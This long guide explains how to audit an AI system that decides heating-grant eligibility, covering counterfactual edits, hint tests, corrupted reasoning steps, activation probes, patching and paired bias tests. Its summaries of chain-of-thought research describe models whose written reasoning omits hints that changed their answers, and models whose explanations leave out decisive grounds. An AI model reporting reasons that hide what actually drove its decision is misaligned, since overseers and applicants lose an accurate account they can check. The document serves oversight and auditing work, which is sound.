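The original applicant is 58, receives a disability benefit, has an income of $1,950 a month, and spends $90 a week on prescriptions. Suppose the system approves her and cites the disability benefit and the prescription costs. The auditor changes "$90 a week" to "$90 a month" in one copy of her letter and removes the disability benefit from another. Either change makes her ineligible. If the system still approves either copy, the auditor should first check whether it registered the change. If it did, the decision did not depend on that fact in the way the rule requires.

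An unchanged decision doesn't always count against the stated reason. A 63-year-old with the same letter would qualify with or without the disability benefit, so removing it from the letter shouldn't change the decision. The auditor should choose an applicant whose eligibility depends on the cited fact, and use the answer key to work out the correct result for each changed letter.

In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) ran tests like this on Claude, GPT and Gemini models in eight configurations. Each model matched 100 invented clients with financial advisers and, for each client, named three of 18 details as the most influential. The researchers then changed one detail at a time to a very different value and counted how often the model chose another adviser. In 57.6% of responses, at least one unnamed detail had more influence than the weakest of the three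 named details.

That comparison is harsh, because it sets the strongest of 15 unnamed details against the weakest of three named ones, with only three trials for each. When the models rated risky prompts, which had only three or four features, the figure was 25.8%. Also, no written rule makes particular facts decisive when picking an adviser. But the result is a good reason to test changes to facts the model leaves out of its reasons as well as those it cites.

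Pawar and colleagues also tried the reverse, keeping one detail and masking the other 17. By this measure, GPT-5.4 left out a stronger detail in 76% of its adviser responses without reasoning and in 40% at its highest reasoning setting. This test suits eligibility decisions less well, because a model given only the prescription costs should abstain.

The auditor can also ask the model which change to the letter would reverse its decision, then make that change and see whether the decision reverses. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that each doubling in model size went with a 12-percentage-point rise in the share of suggested changes that worked, so an agency that runs a small model should expect less reliable suggestions.

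A more general test is whether the explanation helps an observer predict other decisions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used five language models as observers. The observers received a model's answer to one case, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and predicted its answer to a similar case, first without the model's explanation and then with it. The explanations reduced the observers' errors for all 18 models tested, by 11 to 37%. But 5 to 15% of the explanations left all five observers with the wrong prediction.

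For the heating grant, the auditor could ask a caseworker to use the system's explanation to predict its decision if the applicant spent $60 a week ($260 a month) on medical costs. An explanation that the applicant has "high medical costs" is little help, while one that gives the $300 threshold should lead the caseworker to predict a refusal. If the system approves the applicant, that explanation was misleading.

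### Adding a detail that should not matter

The auditor can add a sentence irrelevant to eligibility to the letter, such as "My neighbour says I won't qualify." If the system approves the original letter every time and refuses the new one every time, the remark affected the decision. The auditor then checks whether the written reasoning mentions it.

Researchers have used this design since Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models hints such as a suggested answer from a supposed expert. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), the hints changed the models' answers but did not appear in their written reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic extended the test to models trained to reason at length. They put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions, including a user's opinion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata,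 and examined the cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer, so longer reasoning is not evidence that a model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1, with 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on model family and training method than on size. These rates are approximate, because three ways of classifying the same responses gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Models acknowledged a user's opinion only 53.9% of the time, which matters for benefits because applicants often give opinions in their letters about whether they qualify.

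Some researchers think these studies prove less than they seem to. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that leaving out a hint does not by itself make the reasoning unfaithful, since no step-by-step account can include everything a model computes. *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* adds that nobody knows how a model reached its conclusion, so the account can't be checked against it. These are fair objections to general claims about whether written reasoning is faithful, but they matter less to an audit. If a neighbour's remark changes the decision, the system has a fault, and if the reasoning omits the remark, a reviewer who reads only the reasoning won't find that fault.

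### When the model needs its written steps

The best evidence in favour of written reasoning comes from *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. (CoT is short for chain of thought, another name for written reasoning.) The study starts from a weakness in the hint studies, whose hints were so simple that a model could use them without writing anything down. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B maths problems they could not solve, along with clues that ranged from trivial to complicated. A complicated clue might contain a calculation whose result was the answer.

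In 21,272 runs, the clue was too complicated to use without written steps. METR found only three of these runs in which the model might have left out both its use of the clue and the steps of working it out. The models did not always say that they were using a clue, but they almost always wrote out the calculation. An automated detector given the reasoning but not the clue correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that did not.

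A model's written steps are reassuring only when the model needs to write them, which depends on both the model and the task. In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot found that almost all the models tested solved puzzles with up to three constraints without writing any steps, although two open models needed them. Most models needed written steps to multiply large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not.

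The heating grant's rules are short enough that a strong model could probably decide most cases without written steps. To find out, the auditor can run the test cases twice, once as usual and once with an instruction to answer immediately. If accuracy hardly falls, the model may be writing its reasoning to fit a decision it could have made without it. If accuracy falls a lot, as it might for a programme with dozens of linked amounts, the model probably relies partly on the written steps to reach its decisions.

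### Corrupting a written step

Where the auditor can edit the written reasoning, a more direct test is possible. For the heating-grant applicant, it might run like this:

1. She spends $90 a week, which is $390 a month.
2. That is more than $300, so her limit is $2,200.
3. Her income of $1,950 is within the limit.
4. She receives a disability benefit, so she is eligible.

The auditor changes the first step to "She spends $90 a month", deletes everything after it and has the model continue. If the model applies the $1,800 limit and refuses her, the decision follows from the written step. If it approves her, the auditor should read the new text, because the model may have corrected the step to match the letter, which is a good result. If there is no correction, the model probably did not rely on that step.

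Lanham and colleagues introduced tests of this kind in 2023, cutting short the reasoning of Claude models or adding mistakes to it. According to Young, the answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found a similar difference between tasks. Replacing one selected step with text from another problem changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points overall, but lowered it by 8.8 points on logic problems whose steps depend closely on one another. Eligibility rules with chains of exceptions are more like those logic problems than the other tasks.

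Auditors need to delete the conclusion as well as the steps after the false one, because small models mostly copy a stated answer, as Garcia (2026) found in *The Last Word Often Wins*. Corrupting the last third of a maths solution lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B by 76 percentage points when the solution ended with its answer, but by only four when Garcia had removed that line. The effect almost disappeared in a model ten times larger. Garcia also recommends asking the question with no reasoning supplied. A model that can decide from the letter alone may ignore a corrupted step, and its correct answer is then weak evidence of how it uses its own reasoning.

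### Finding routes the model never considered

Suppose the system refuses a 58-year-old with an income of $2,300 and gives only two reasons, that she is under 60 and that her income is too high. The refusal is correct, but the explanation omits the disability route. The answer key shows which criteria an explanation should cover. If every applicant has to meet a requirement, such as residence, failing it is enough to explain a refusal. But a refusal based on age also has to rule out the disability benefit, because an applicant can qualify through either one. To explain an approval, the system only has to show that the applicant met all the criteria for one route.

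In *RGDT-Bench*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 86,784 responses from six open models to questions about policies, contracts, regulations and basketball transactions, and checked the stated grounds against a reference. On average, 40.2% of the correct decisions had incomplete or inconsistent grounds, ranging from 24.8% for the best model to 76.7% for the weakest.

These figures are probably too high. People reviewed 360 of the responses and found that the automatic check recognised only 78.5% of the complete explanations. The benchmark also counts an explanation as incomplete if it omits a required ground, even when the others are enough to reach the answer. But omissions are hard to spot without an answer key. The best of 17 existing automatic evaluators scored 57.7% at telling complete explanations from incomplete ones, where guessing would score 50%. An auditor should therefore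 use the answer key rather than ask another model whether an explanation looks complete.

The model may have applied a criterion that its list omits. To check, the auditor can lower the applicant's income to $1,700, so that only the age or disability condition is unmet, and then add a disability benefit to the letter. If the refusal changes to an approval, disability does affect the decision and only the explanation needs correcting. If the model still refuses her, the system will turn away people who qualify through disability.

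### What the notice should contain

A notice can be true and still mislead the applicant. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) describes a family that applies for public housing but has assets above the limit and owns a home, either of which bars admission. Gemma-4-12B's output listed only the excess assets as a reason. If the family reduced its assets and reapplied, it would be refused again because of the home.

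The same could happen with the heating grant. A 58-year-old with no disability benefit, $390 in monthly medical costs and an income of $2,300 fails two requirements. If the notice mentions only her income, she might cut her working hours to get below $2,200 and then learn that she is still ineligible because of the other requirement.

Arunkumar tested whether changing the facts cited in a model's explanation could reverse the refusal, using 20 models and seven sets of rules, including those for SNAP, public housing and student aid. In cases with several reasons for refusal, changing the cited facts could reverse it 92 to 99% of the time for the five frontier models, but only 23 to 70% of the time for the smallest open models. The frontier models' average fell to 84% when there were four or more independent reasons. Telling the models to name every rule behind the refusal helped all the open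 models that had room to improve.

Even these scores are generous, because an explanation counts as successful if any change to the cited facts would reverse the decision, whether or not the model suggested that change. When three small open models had to say what the person should change, following their advice exactly led to approval in only 17 to 21% of cases.

A notice based on a model's visible answer can also leave out something that influenced the decision. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced a reasoning model. In 55.4% of them, the response acknowledged the hint in the reasoning but not in the visible answer. Publishing the full reasoning would only partly solve this, since 11.8% of the responses mentioned the hint in neither place.

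### Producing and checking the notice

The safest source is the record of criterion results. When code makes the decision, those results did produce it, because the code used nothing else. The code can select every requirement that the applicant failed, and a template or a language model can put them into plain words, much as VERDICT words its solver's results. For the applicant who fails two requirements, the notice might read:

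> We refused your application for two separate reasons. You must be at least 60 or receive a disability benefit. We recorded your age as 58 and found no disability benefit. Your monthly income must also be at most $2,200, and we recorded $2,300. If any of these facts are wrong, please tell us.

Before it goes out, the agency can run these checks:

1. Compare every fact, amount and rule in the notice with the record, and reject the notice if any is missing, added or different.
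2. Attach the passage from the letter that supports each recorded fact, so the applicant can see how the system read it.
3. Change the facts that the notice gives as reasons and run the code again. Correcting only the income should still lead to a refusal, while correcting the income and adding a disability benefit should lead to an approval.
4. Remove any advice that the applicant can't follow, such as becoming older, and state plainly when no change open to her would help.

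Running the code is better than asking a language model to approve the notice. Arunkumar had three models judge explanations. When asked whether the reasons were correct, the models gave high marks to 84 to 89% of the explanations and were little better than chance at spotting the ones that would leave people refused again. GPT-6 Luna was very good at spotting these when asked whether acting on the explanation would work, but running the code gives an exact answer.

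A record of criterion results does not show why the model extracted a particular fact. The neighbour's remark might lead the model to overlook the disability benefit, and the notice would then accurately report that the system found none. The tests with changed letters therefore still apply to extraction and to any field that contains a judgment.

If a single model reads the letter and decides, the agency has no such record. It can still run the extracted facts through the answer key's code and send the notice only if the code and the model reach the same result. The notice then gives lawful grounds that the applicant can dispute, but the agency should not present them as the model's reasons. It also should not claim to have considered every route to eligibility, as TennCare's notices did, unless the log records that the code tested each one.

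## What happens inside a model when it evaluates rules

An auditor who can run a model's weights can examine its activations as well as its written reasons. Activations are the numbers a model computes between receiving a letter and producing an answer. Researchers have mostly studied them in small open models, on tasks much simpler than assessing a benefits file. They have good evidence about where some models compare a number with a threshold, but know much less about why models get a comparison wrong.

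### Layers, activations, probes and interventions

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, uses 3,584 numbers per token. A model passes these lists through a stack of *layers*. Google's Gemma-3-4B has 34. Within each layer, *attention heads* copy information from one token to another and *neurons* transform the information at each token, producing numbers called *activations*. After the last layer, the model uses the list at the final token to choose the next token.

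In the heating-grant letter, the applicant writes that she spends "$90 a week". The model has to carry this information from those tokens to the token where it gives its decision. Along the way, its activations may come to represent whether a criterion, such as "medical costs exceed $300", is met.

A *linear probe* tests whether a model's activations contain a particular piece of information, such as whether the costs in a letter exceed $300. The auditor runs the model on several hundred letters, saves the activations at one layer and token, and labels each letter by whether it meets that criterion. Training then finds a weight for each activation so that the weighted sum is positive for letters that meet the criterion and negative for the rest. If the probe also classifies new letters correctly, the activations contain that information.

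An *intervention* changes the activations to see whether the output changes. In *activation patching*, the auditor saves the activations from the letter with "$90 a week", runs the model on the same letter with "$90 a month", and overwrites the activations at one layer with the saved ones. If the refusal turns into an approval, the decision depends on something in those activations. *Ablation* replaces activations with an average, which removes the information they carried.

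### Information that a model has but does not use

An auditor's probe may find information that no later component of the model reads. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) demonstrated this with questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. Probes on seven open models identified the larger number 94 to 99% of the time, but the models' own answers were right only 50 to 70% of the time. Mistral-7B's probe was right 96% of the time, while the model almost always gave the second number and so scored 50%.

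The comparison is not quite even, because the prompts for the models' answers included a worked example and the prompts for the probes did not. This difference may explain part of the gap, since two models seemed to imitate the example without using the numbers. But an auditor who had looked only at the probes would have concluded that these models compare numbers well.

Probes can also succeed for the wrong reason. With 3,584 numbers per letter and only a few hundred letters, some weighted sum will fit almost any set of labels, even random ones. The auditor should test the probe on letters it wasn't trained on, and train a second probe on shuffled labels to see how well a probe does by chance.

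A probe's failure to recover information is also weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), a linear probe could not recover the first digit of Gemma 2B's answer to an addition problem at any layer, but three other kinds of probe did better.

### The Harvard eligibility study

The research closest to a benefits decision is the Harvard experiment for which Chun and colleagues generated 256 eligibility cases. Each case contains a paragraph about an applicant, with some irrelevant details, and a set of criteria. In one of them, Brian Hawkins is 41, earns $63,000 a year, has a credit score of 730 and has $29,500 in savings. The rules are:

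```
C1 = age >= 40
C2 = income >= $60,000
G1 = C1 AND C2
C3 = credit score >= 720
C4 = savings >= $25,000
G2 = C3 AND C4
eligible = G1 OR G2
```

The thresholds and the choice of AND or OR vary between cases, but the model always works through the seven lines in this order. For each criterion, it writes down the fact, the threshold, the comparison and the result.

The researchers saved the activations of Ministral 3 8B Reasoning, a small open model, at fixed points in its answer, such as just before it wrote each result. For each line of the rules, they split the 256 cases by whether the correct result was "met" or "not met", then measured how cleanly the activations separated the two groups.

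Their measure, *manifold capacity*, does not require training a probe. Each case is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Projecting the points onto a random subspace with fewer dimensions is like casting the shadow of a solid object on a wall. If the two groups are compact and far apart, a flat boundary can still separate their shadows in a few dimensions, but if they are tangled together, it takes many. N* is the smallest number of dimensions in which a flat boundary can typically separate the groups:

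```
capacity = 2 / N*

N* = average of ‖projection of t onto V‖² over random vectors t
V  = the cone spanned by the points, after reversing the sign
     of every "not met" point
```

The 2 is the number of groups. When the groups are well separated, the points in V all lie in similar directions and the cone is narrow, so the projections are short and N* is small. Capacity falls from 0.2 to 0.05 as N* rises from 10 to 40.

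Capacity rose and fell as the model worked. For C1, it rose while the model evaluated the applicant's age, just before the model wrote the result. It fell as the model moved on to income, then rose again when the model computed G1, which depends on C1. The same pattern appeared when the model wrote in free prose instead of the fixed format, and in a second model, Qwen2.5-7B.

Chun and colleagues compared capacity with probes on a related task, nested true-or-false expressions with 31 operations each. After the model finished an operation, capacity dropped almost to chance level, but probes could still read the result with more than 90% accuracy during the next two operations. They take this to mean that the model keeps old results but arranges them for use only when they are needed. This would save space, which is consistent with the activations varying along only about ten dimensions at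 any time.

The capacity of C1 returns even when the model doesn't write out the logic for G1, so the return is not just preparation for writing the first "Met". Normally, the model writes a line such as "Met AND Met" before giving the result of G1. When the researchers had it write six asterisks in place of the logic for G1, G2 and the final decision, the capacity of C1 and the other criteria still rose at the right moments, and all 256 decisions were still correct. But the earlier lines with the results of C1 and C2 were still in the text, so the model could look them up and didn't have to work them out again silently.

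The accuracy figures are useful to an auditor even without the activations:

| Task | Model | Final answer right | Every step right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility, fixed format | Ministral 3 8B | 256 of 256 | 256 of 256 |
| Eligibility, masked logic lines | Ministral 3 8B | 256 of 256 | 256 of 256 |
| Eligibility, free prose | Ministral 3 8B | 213 of 256 | 197 of 256 |
| Eligibility, free prose | Qwen2.5-7B | 166 of 256 | 111 of 256 |
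| True-or-false expressions, written steps | Ministral 3 8B | 254 of 256 | 251 of 256 |
| True-or-false expressions, written steps | Qwen2.5-14B | 248 of 256 | 242 of 256 |
| True-or-false expressions, written steps | gpt-oss-20b | 200 of 256 | 170 of 256 |

When Ministral had to evaluate the true-or-false expressions without writing any steps, its accuracy fell from 99% to 59%, not far above guessing. It needed the written steps for expressions of that length.

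When the models wrote their steps in free prose, at least 16 of Ministral's 213 correct decisions contained a mistake in one of the steps (a masked error). For Qwen2.5-7B, at least 55 of 166 did, or about a third. The models also had to end with a list of the items the applicant failed. In 26 of the 197 cases where Ministral got every step right, the list or the final answer was still wrong. An agency that copied these lists into its notices would give some applicants the wrong reasons.

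The perfect scores came from tests that used tidy paragraphs and a fixed format. Every case had four criteria in the same arrangement and no exceptions like the heating grant's UNLESS clause. The models were also small, and Chun and colleagues do not know whether much larger ones behave the same way.

The capacity measurements are correlational, since the researchers never changed a criterion's separability to see whether the decision changed. They conclude that the model needs this separability to compute the next result, but the separability could be a by-product of the computation. Capacity also describes a set of cases with known answers, so auditors can't use it to identify an individual applicant's letter that the model has likely misjudged.

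### Interventions on comparisons

In *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), Wu, Geiger and colleagues used interventions to find out how Alpaca, an early open model, applies a simple rule. They gave it a price range and an amount, and told it to answer yes only if the amount was within the range. A model could do this by checking the lower and upper limits separately, or by measuring how far the amount is from the middle of the range.

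Swapping activations between prompts can distinguish these methods. Suppose the range is $3 to $8, so $5 is above the lower limit and $2 is not. If Alpaca stores the result of this lower-limit check, copying the stored result from the $2 prompt into the $5 prompt should change its answer from yes to no.

The researchers searched the activations for places that behaved as each method predicts, then measured how often a swap produced the predicted answer. At the best location, the rate was 90% for checking the lower limit and 86% for checking both limits separately, but only 70% for measuring distance from the middle and 72% for treating the range as a single unit. Random directions in the activations gave rates of about 50% for the limit checks and 60% for the other two methods.

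Alpaca answered 85% of the prompts correctly. On 1,000 prompts it got wrong, the predictions based on both limit checks were still right 71% of the time, so the model seems to have used much the same method when it failed. Finding a sensible method inside a model therefore doesn't guarantee that the model's decisions are correct.

Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, studied a rule with the same form as many benefit provisions: if the number is greater than 5, output "dog", otherwise output "cat". Changing the number from 7 to 3 changes both the result of the comparison and the answer, so a patch between those two prompts cannot show which of them a layer holds. The researchers solved this by adding prompts in which the rule's answers are reversed:

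| Prompt | Answer for numbers above 5 | Number | Above 5? | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | dog | 7 | yes | dog |
| New number | dog | 3 | no | cat |
| Reversed answers | cat | 7 | yes | cat |
| Both changes | cat | 3 | no | dog |

They copied the activations at the last token from each of the other prompts into the original, one layer at a time. If a layer holds the result of the comparison, copying from "reversed answers" should not change the model's answer, because 7 is above 5 in both prompts. Copying from "both changes" should change the answer from "dog" to "cat", even though the correct answer to both prompts is "dog". If the layer holds the answer word instead, copying from "reversed answers" should change the answer to "cat", and copying from "both changes" should leave it as "dog".

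The experiment covered Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B, each in six languages. At a layer near the middle of each model, patching from "new number" changed the answer 96 to 100% of the time, while patching from "reversed answers" changed it at most 2% of the time. That layer also met a strict standard for holding only the result of the comparison in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and language, and narrowly missed it in the other, Qwen3-8B in Tamil. In later layers the pattern reversed, which means the activations there held the answer word.

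This is strong evidence that these models compute whether the condition holds before they select their output. The result also held in Gemma-3-4B when the answers were word pairs an agency might use, such as "flag" and "approve". But the task involved a single comparison with no AND, OR or exception, and the researchers kept only the cases the model answered correctly.

Researchers also looked for a general switch between answers. The direction they found in the activations turned "dog" into "cat" every time, but it worked at most 1.3% of the time when the answers were "fox" and "owl". An auditor who finds a direction that turns "eligible" into "ineligible" should therefore check whether it also turns "approve" into "refuse" before calling it the model's eligibility decision.

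To apply a threshold, a model has to compare two numbers. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, asked Qwen2.5-7B for the larger of two numbers. One attention head copied information about the first number to the position of the second, and 12 neurons in two layers did most of the comparison. When the researchers patched activations from the pair 60 and 10 into a prompt with 3 and 10, the model answered 3. The patched activations indicated that the first number was larger, and the model then copied the first number from the prompt.

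Some of the neurons compared numbers only within a limited range, and later neurons combined their results. If models handle dollar amounts in a similar way, a model could be reliable at $300 and less reliable at $1,800, which is another reason to test every threshold. The study can't show how well the mechanism works for close amounts, such as an income of $1,950 and a limit of $1,800, because the researchers left out pairs with the same first digit.

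### Interventions on combined conditions

The most detailed evidence on AND, OR and NOT comes from *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026). In a typical prompt, A is true, B is false, C is defined as "not A or not B", and the model has to work out whether C is true. The study covered 11 rules of logic and four models, with one or two steps of reasoning per problem.

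Chen and colleagues first replaced the activations for one part of the prompt at a time with an average. Replacing the facts did the most damage in early layers, the logical expression in middle layers, and the question in late layers. The order stayed the same when the expression came before the facts, so it does not just reflect the layout of the prompt.

They then disabled particular attention heads and, in Qwen3-14B, measured the change in the probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. Disabling 64 heads that look up the facts lowered this difference by 0.74, while disabling 64 heads with no identified role raised it by 0.04. Disabling the most important heads of all three types they had identified lowered accuracy from 94.8% to 53.0%, close to guessing.

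The results were less clear in other models. Llama-3.1-8B dropped to about the same accuracy whichever type of head the researchers disabled, and Mistral-7B got much worse even when they disabled heads at random. They also analysed only problems that a model solved both before and after they changed a fact, so the study describes how these models succeed and cannot explain their errors. These problems made up about 75% of the main version of the test for the Qwen models, but only 35 to 40% for Llama and Mistral.

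An auditor can't assume that a finding about one model applies to another. *A Implies B* (2024) studied a simpler logic problem in Mistral-7B and two Gemma models, and found similar but not identical mechanisms.

### How the method can create a finding

Researchers often describe their findings as a *circuit*, a small set of components that preserves a behaviour when the rest are disabled. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, show how much such a finding can depend on software details. They trained models to predict the next step in short logical proofs, and compared an ordinary model with one in which 75% of the weights were fixed at zero.

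On cases that both models solved, the overlap between the two models' ten most important attention heads was 0.666, where 1 would mean the same ten heads. But many heads had tied scores, and the software broke ties by list order, which favoured the same heads in both models. When the researchers broke ties at random, using the same circuits and scores, the overlap fell to 0.028.

A flexible search can also find structure by accident. Wu and colleagues ran their search on a model with random weights, which could not do the price task at all. At some locations, up to 69% of the swaps gave the predicted answer, compared with 66% for always giving the most common answer. This apparent finding disappeared when they changed the prompts, while the finding in Alpaca held with new price ranges and irrelevant text.

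If a vendor presents a circuit as evidence that its model applies the rules properly, the auditor should ask how the vendor selected the components, how it broke ties, and what a random selection of components would have scored. The auditor should also ask to see the circuit's results on prompts that were not used to find it.

### Can activations reveal a wrong decision?

An agency would benefit most from a measure of the model's internal workings that flagged wrong decisions. The best attempt among these studies is *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2025), from Meta. The researchers replaced parts of Llama 3.1 8B with substitutes that are easier to interpret, and traced which internal features influenced each step the model wrote. They then trained a classifier to recognise wrong steps from the pattern of influences.

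The middle columns of this table give the chance that a method assigns a higher error score to a randomly chosen wrong step than to a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Task | Meta's classifier | Best other method | Linear probe | Correct steps flagged when the classifier catches 95% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false expressions | 76% | 59% | 53% | 79% |
| Arithmetic | 92% | 76% | 54% | 37% |
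| School maths problems | 70% | 63% | 56% | 80% |

The classifier beat every alternative, but the last column shows that it is still far from practical use. Only 0.2% of the steps in the true-or-false task were wrong, which is 20 in every 10,000. Catching 19 of those 20 would mean also flagging about 7,900 correct steps. The researchers also consider the method too slow for routine checking.

The classifiers also transferred poorly between tasks. One trained on arithmetic scored 57% on school maths problems, below the best simpler method, and one trained on true-or-false expressions scored 44%. An agency could not expect a classifier trained on maths problems to work on letters about prescriptions and rent.

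The internal features did help explain some individual errors. Llama had to compute 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), but after adding 5 and 9 it multiplied by 7 too early. The researchers found an unusually active feature associated with multiplication and set it to zero. The model then added the remaining 7 before multiplying and got the right answer, 147.

None of the studies described here has shown that an internal measure can predict which eligibility decisions are wrong. In the Harvard study's true-or-false task, operations with lower capacity tended to have lower accuracy when the model masked its logic. But that relationship is between averages over many cases, so it does not identify individual errors.

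To show that a measure works, researchers would have to train it on one set of letters and test it on letters from a programme not in that set. It would also have to find more errors than simpler checks, such as whether the model gives different decisions when run several times on the same letter. Until someone does this, an agency should not approve or reject a system based on its activations.

### What an auditor can do with the weights

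Interventions are most useful after a paired test has found a fault. Suppose an open model rejects the heating-grant applicant even though she spends $90 a week on prescriptions. The auditor can train a probe on other letters to detect whether medical costs exceed $300, then apply it to hers. If the probe indicates that they do, the model may have read the fact correctly but failed to use it; otherwise, the mistake may have happened during reading. Since probes can be wrong in either direction, the auditor should check the result by giving the model the verified facts.

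Patching can then show where the decision comes to depend on her medical costs:

1. Choose pairs of letters that the model decides correctly and that differ in one fact, such as "$90 a week" and "$90 a month".
2. Copy the activations from one letter to the other, one layer at a time, and record how often the decision changes.
3. As a control, copy activations from a letter that gives the same medical costs in different words. The decision should stay the same.
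4. Repeat the test with new amounts, new wording and different words for the decision.
5. Patch the letters that the model gets wrong in the same way, and look for the layer where they start to differ from the others.

This doesn't have to take much computing time for a small model. Thavarasa and Sukumar needed one to two hours on a single graphics processor to test Gemma-3-4B in one language. But real letters are longer and vary more than their prompts, so lining up the same fact across many letters would take extra work.

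If code applies the rules and the model only extracts facts, auditors have less reason to examine the model's activations, because only the extraction happens there.

### What is possible through an interface alone

Many agencies will use a commercial model through an interface that returns only text, so the auditor can't train probes or patch activations. Studying an open model instead won't settle how the commercial one works, since even similar models can differ internally.

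The auditor can still run some of the same experiments from outside the model. Masking the logic lines and making the model answer immediately both require only a change to the prompt. The prompts with reversed answers can also test whether a model follows the rule. An auditor can tell the model to write "A" for eligible and "B" for ineligible, then switch the letters and check whether the decisions stay the same, as they should.

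Some interfaces also return the model's scores for possible next words. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) made a model choose between "A" for approving a mortgage and "B" for denying it, and recorded both its decision and the gap between the two scores. In a benefits audit, that gap could show that an irrelevant remark had brought the model close to a refusal, even if the decision stayed the same. It would not show how the remark had that effect.

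An agency that wants more than this should ask for it before signing the contract. The vendor could run patching tests on cases that the auditor supplies, or let the auditor run them on the vendor's computers. Either way, the auditor should choose the cases and keep some secret until the vendor has settled on its method, so that the vendor can't adjust the method until it finds a reassuring result.

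## Testing whether groups are treated alike

Two heating-grant applicants with the same relevant facts should get the same decision, whatever their names, languages or neighbourhoods. Because the grant's rule determines who is eligible, an auditor can count how many eligible people in each group the system refuses. Most audits of hiring bias can't make this count, because nobody knows for certain which candidates deserved an interview.

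Unequal approval rates alone don't prove unfair treatment. Suppose the system approves 60% of applicants from one side of town and 30% from the other. The rule itself may produce the gap if more applicants on the first side qualify because they are over 60 or have low incomes. The auditor can check by applying the rule to every applicant's verified facts. If that also gives approval rates of 60% and 30%, better software won't close the gap, though the agency's lawyers may still need to consider whether the rule is lawful.

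Age and disability need special care because the rule uses them. Changing an applicant's age from 58 to 63 can change the correct result, so a different decision is no sign of bias. The auditor can instead compare applicants aged 63 and 81, who both meet the age criterion, or applicants who receive disability benefits for depression and for a back injury. The auditor should also test the disability route separately, because TennCare's failures affected categories for disabled people.

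### Paired tests

A paired test for bias changes one signal of group membership and keeps every relevant fact the same. The signal might be a name, a dialect, the language of the letter, the writer's fluency or an irrelevant trait such as religion. Fluency is a realistic concern because an algorithm in Rotterdam ranked welfare recipients partly on how well they spoke Dutch, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*.

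1. Choose letters with known correct results, including many close to a threshold or dependent on an exception.
2. Copy each letter and change the signal. Use several names for each group, and give every name to the same set of letters.
3. Have someone check the facts in both versions, as for any invented letter.
4. Run both versions, and also run the original twice to see how often the decision changes by itself.
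5. Count the changes in each direction and compare them with the answer key.

Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 different letters, each with two names that suggest different ethnic groups:

| | Second name approved | Second name refused |
|---|---|---|
| First name approved | 520 | 30 |
| First name refused | 12 | 438 |

The approval rate is 55.0% with the first name and 53.2% with the second. *McNemar's test* uses only the 42 pairs in which the decision changed. If the names made no difference, each of those changes would be equally likely to favor either name.

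```
(30 − 12)² / (30 + 12) = 7.7
```

If the name had no effect, a value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time. By an exact calculation, the chance of a split at least as uneven as 30 to 12 would be about 0.8%, so the name probably affects decisions. The gap is 1.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.5 to 3.1.

In each of the 42 pairs where the decision changed, one of the two decisions must be wrong, because the relevant facts are identical, and the answer key shows which one. If 24 of the 30 pairs approved only under the first name concern eligible applicants, the system wrongly denied those 24 under the second name and wrongly approved the other six under the first. The key also shows mistakes in the 958 unchanged pairs, where the system may have got both versions wrong.

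A split of 21 to 21 would show no bias towards either name, but the system would still have made 42 inconsistent decisions. If its decisions change about as often when the auditor runs the same letter twice, the fault is general instability.

The calculation needs 1,000 different letters, because variants of one letter count as one case. Using only one name for each group is also risky. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) traces its only apparent pattern to a single name.

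An average can also hide bias that affects only borderline applicants. The mortgage audit in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* therefore allows the effect of a Black name to differ between credit-score bands. For the heating grant, the auditor could report results separately for people with incomes below $1,800, between the two limits, and above $2,200.

### Comparing error rates between groups

Paired tests use constructed differences. To learn how the system treats the people who actually apply, the auditor needs real files from each group, with verified facts. In this invented example, experts checked 500 eligible and 500 ineligible applicants from each group, all with complete files:

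| Error | Wrote in English | Sent a translated letter |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful denials | 20 of 500 (4%) | 40 of 500 (8%) |
| Wrongful approvals | 15 of 500 (3%) | 15 of 500 (3%) |
| Needless abstentions | 20 of 1,000 (2%) | 30 of 1,000 (3%) |
| Needless requests for documents | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 120 of 1,000 (12%) |
| Wrong result for the medical-costs criterion | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 90 of 1,000 (9%) |
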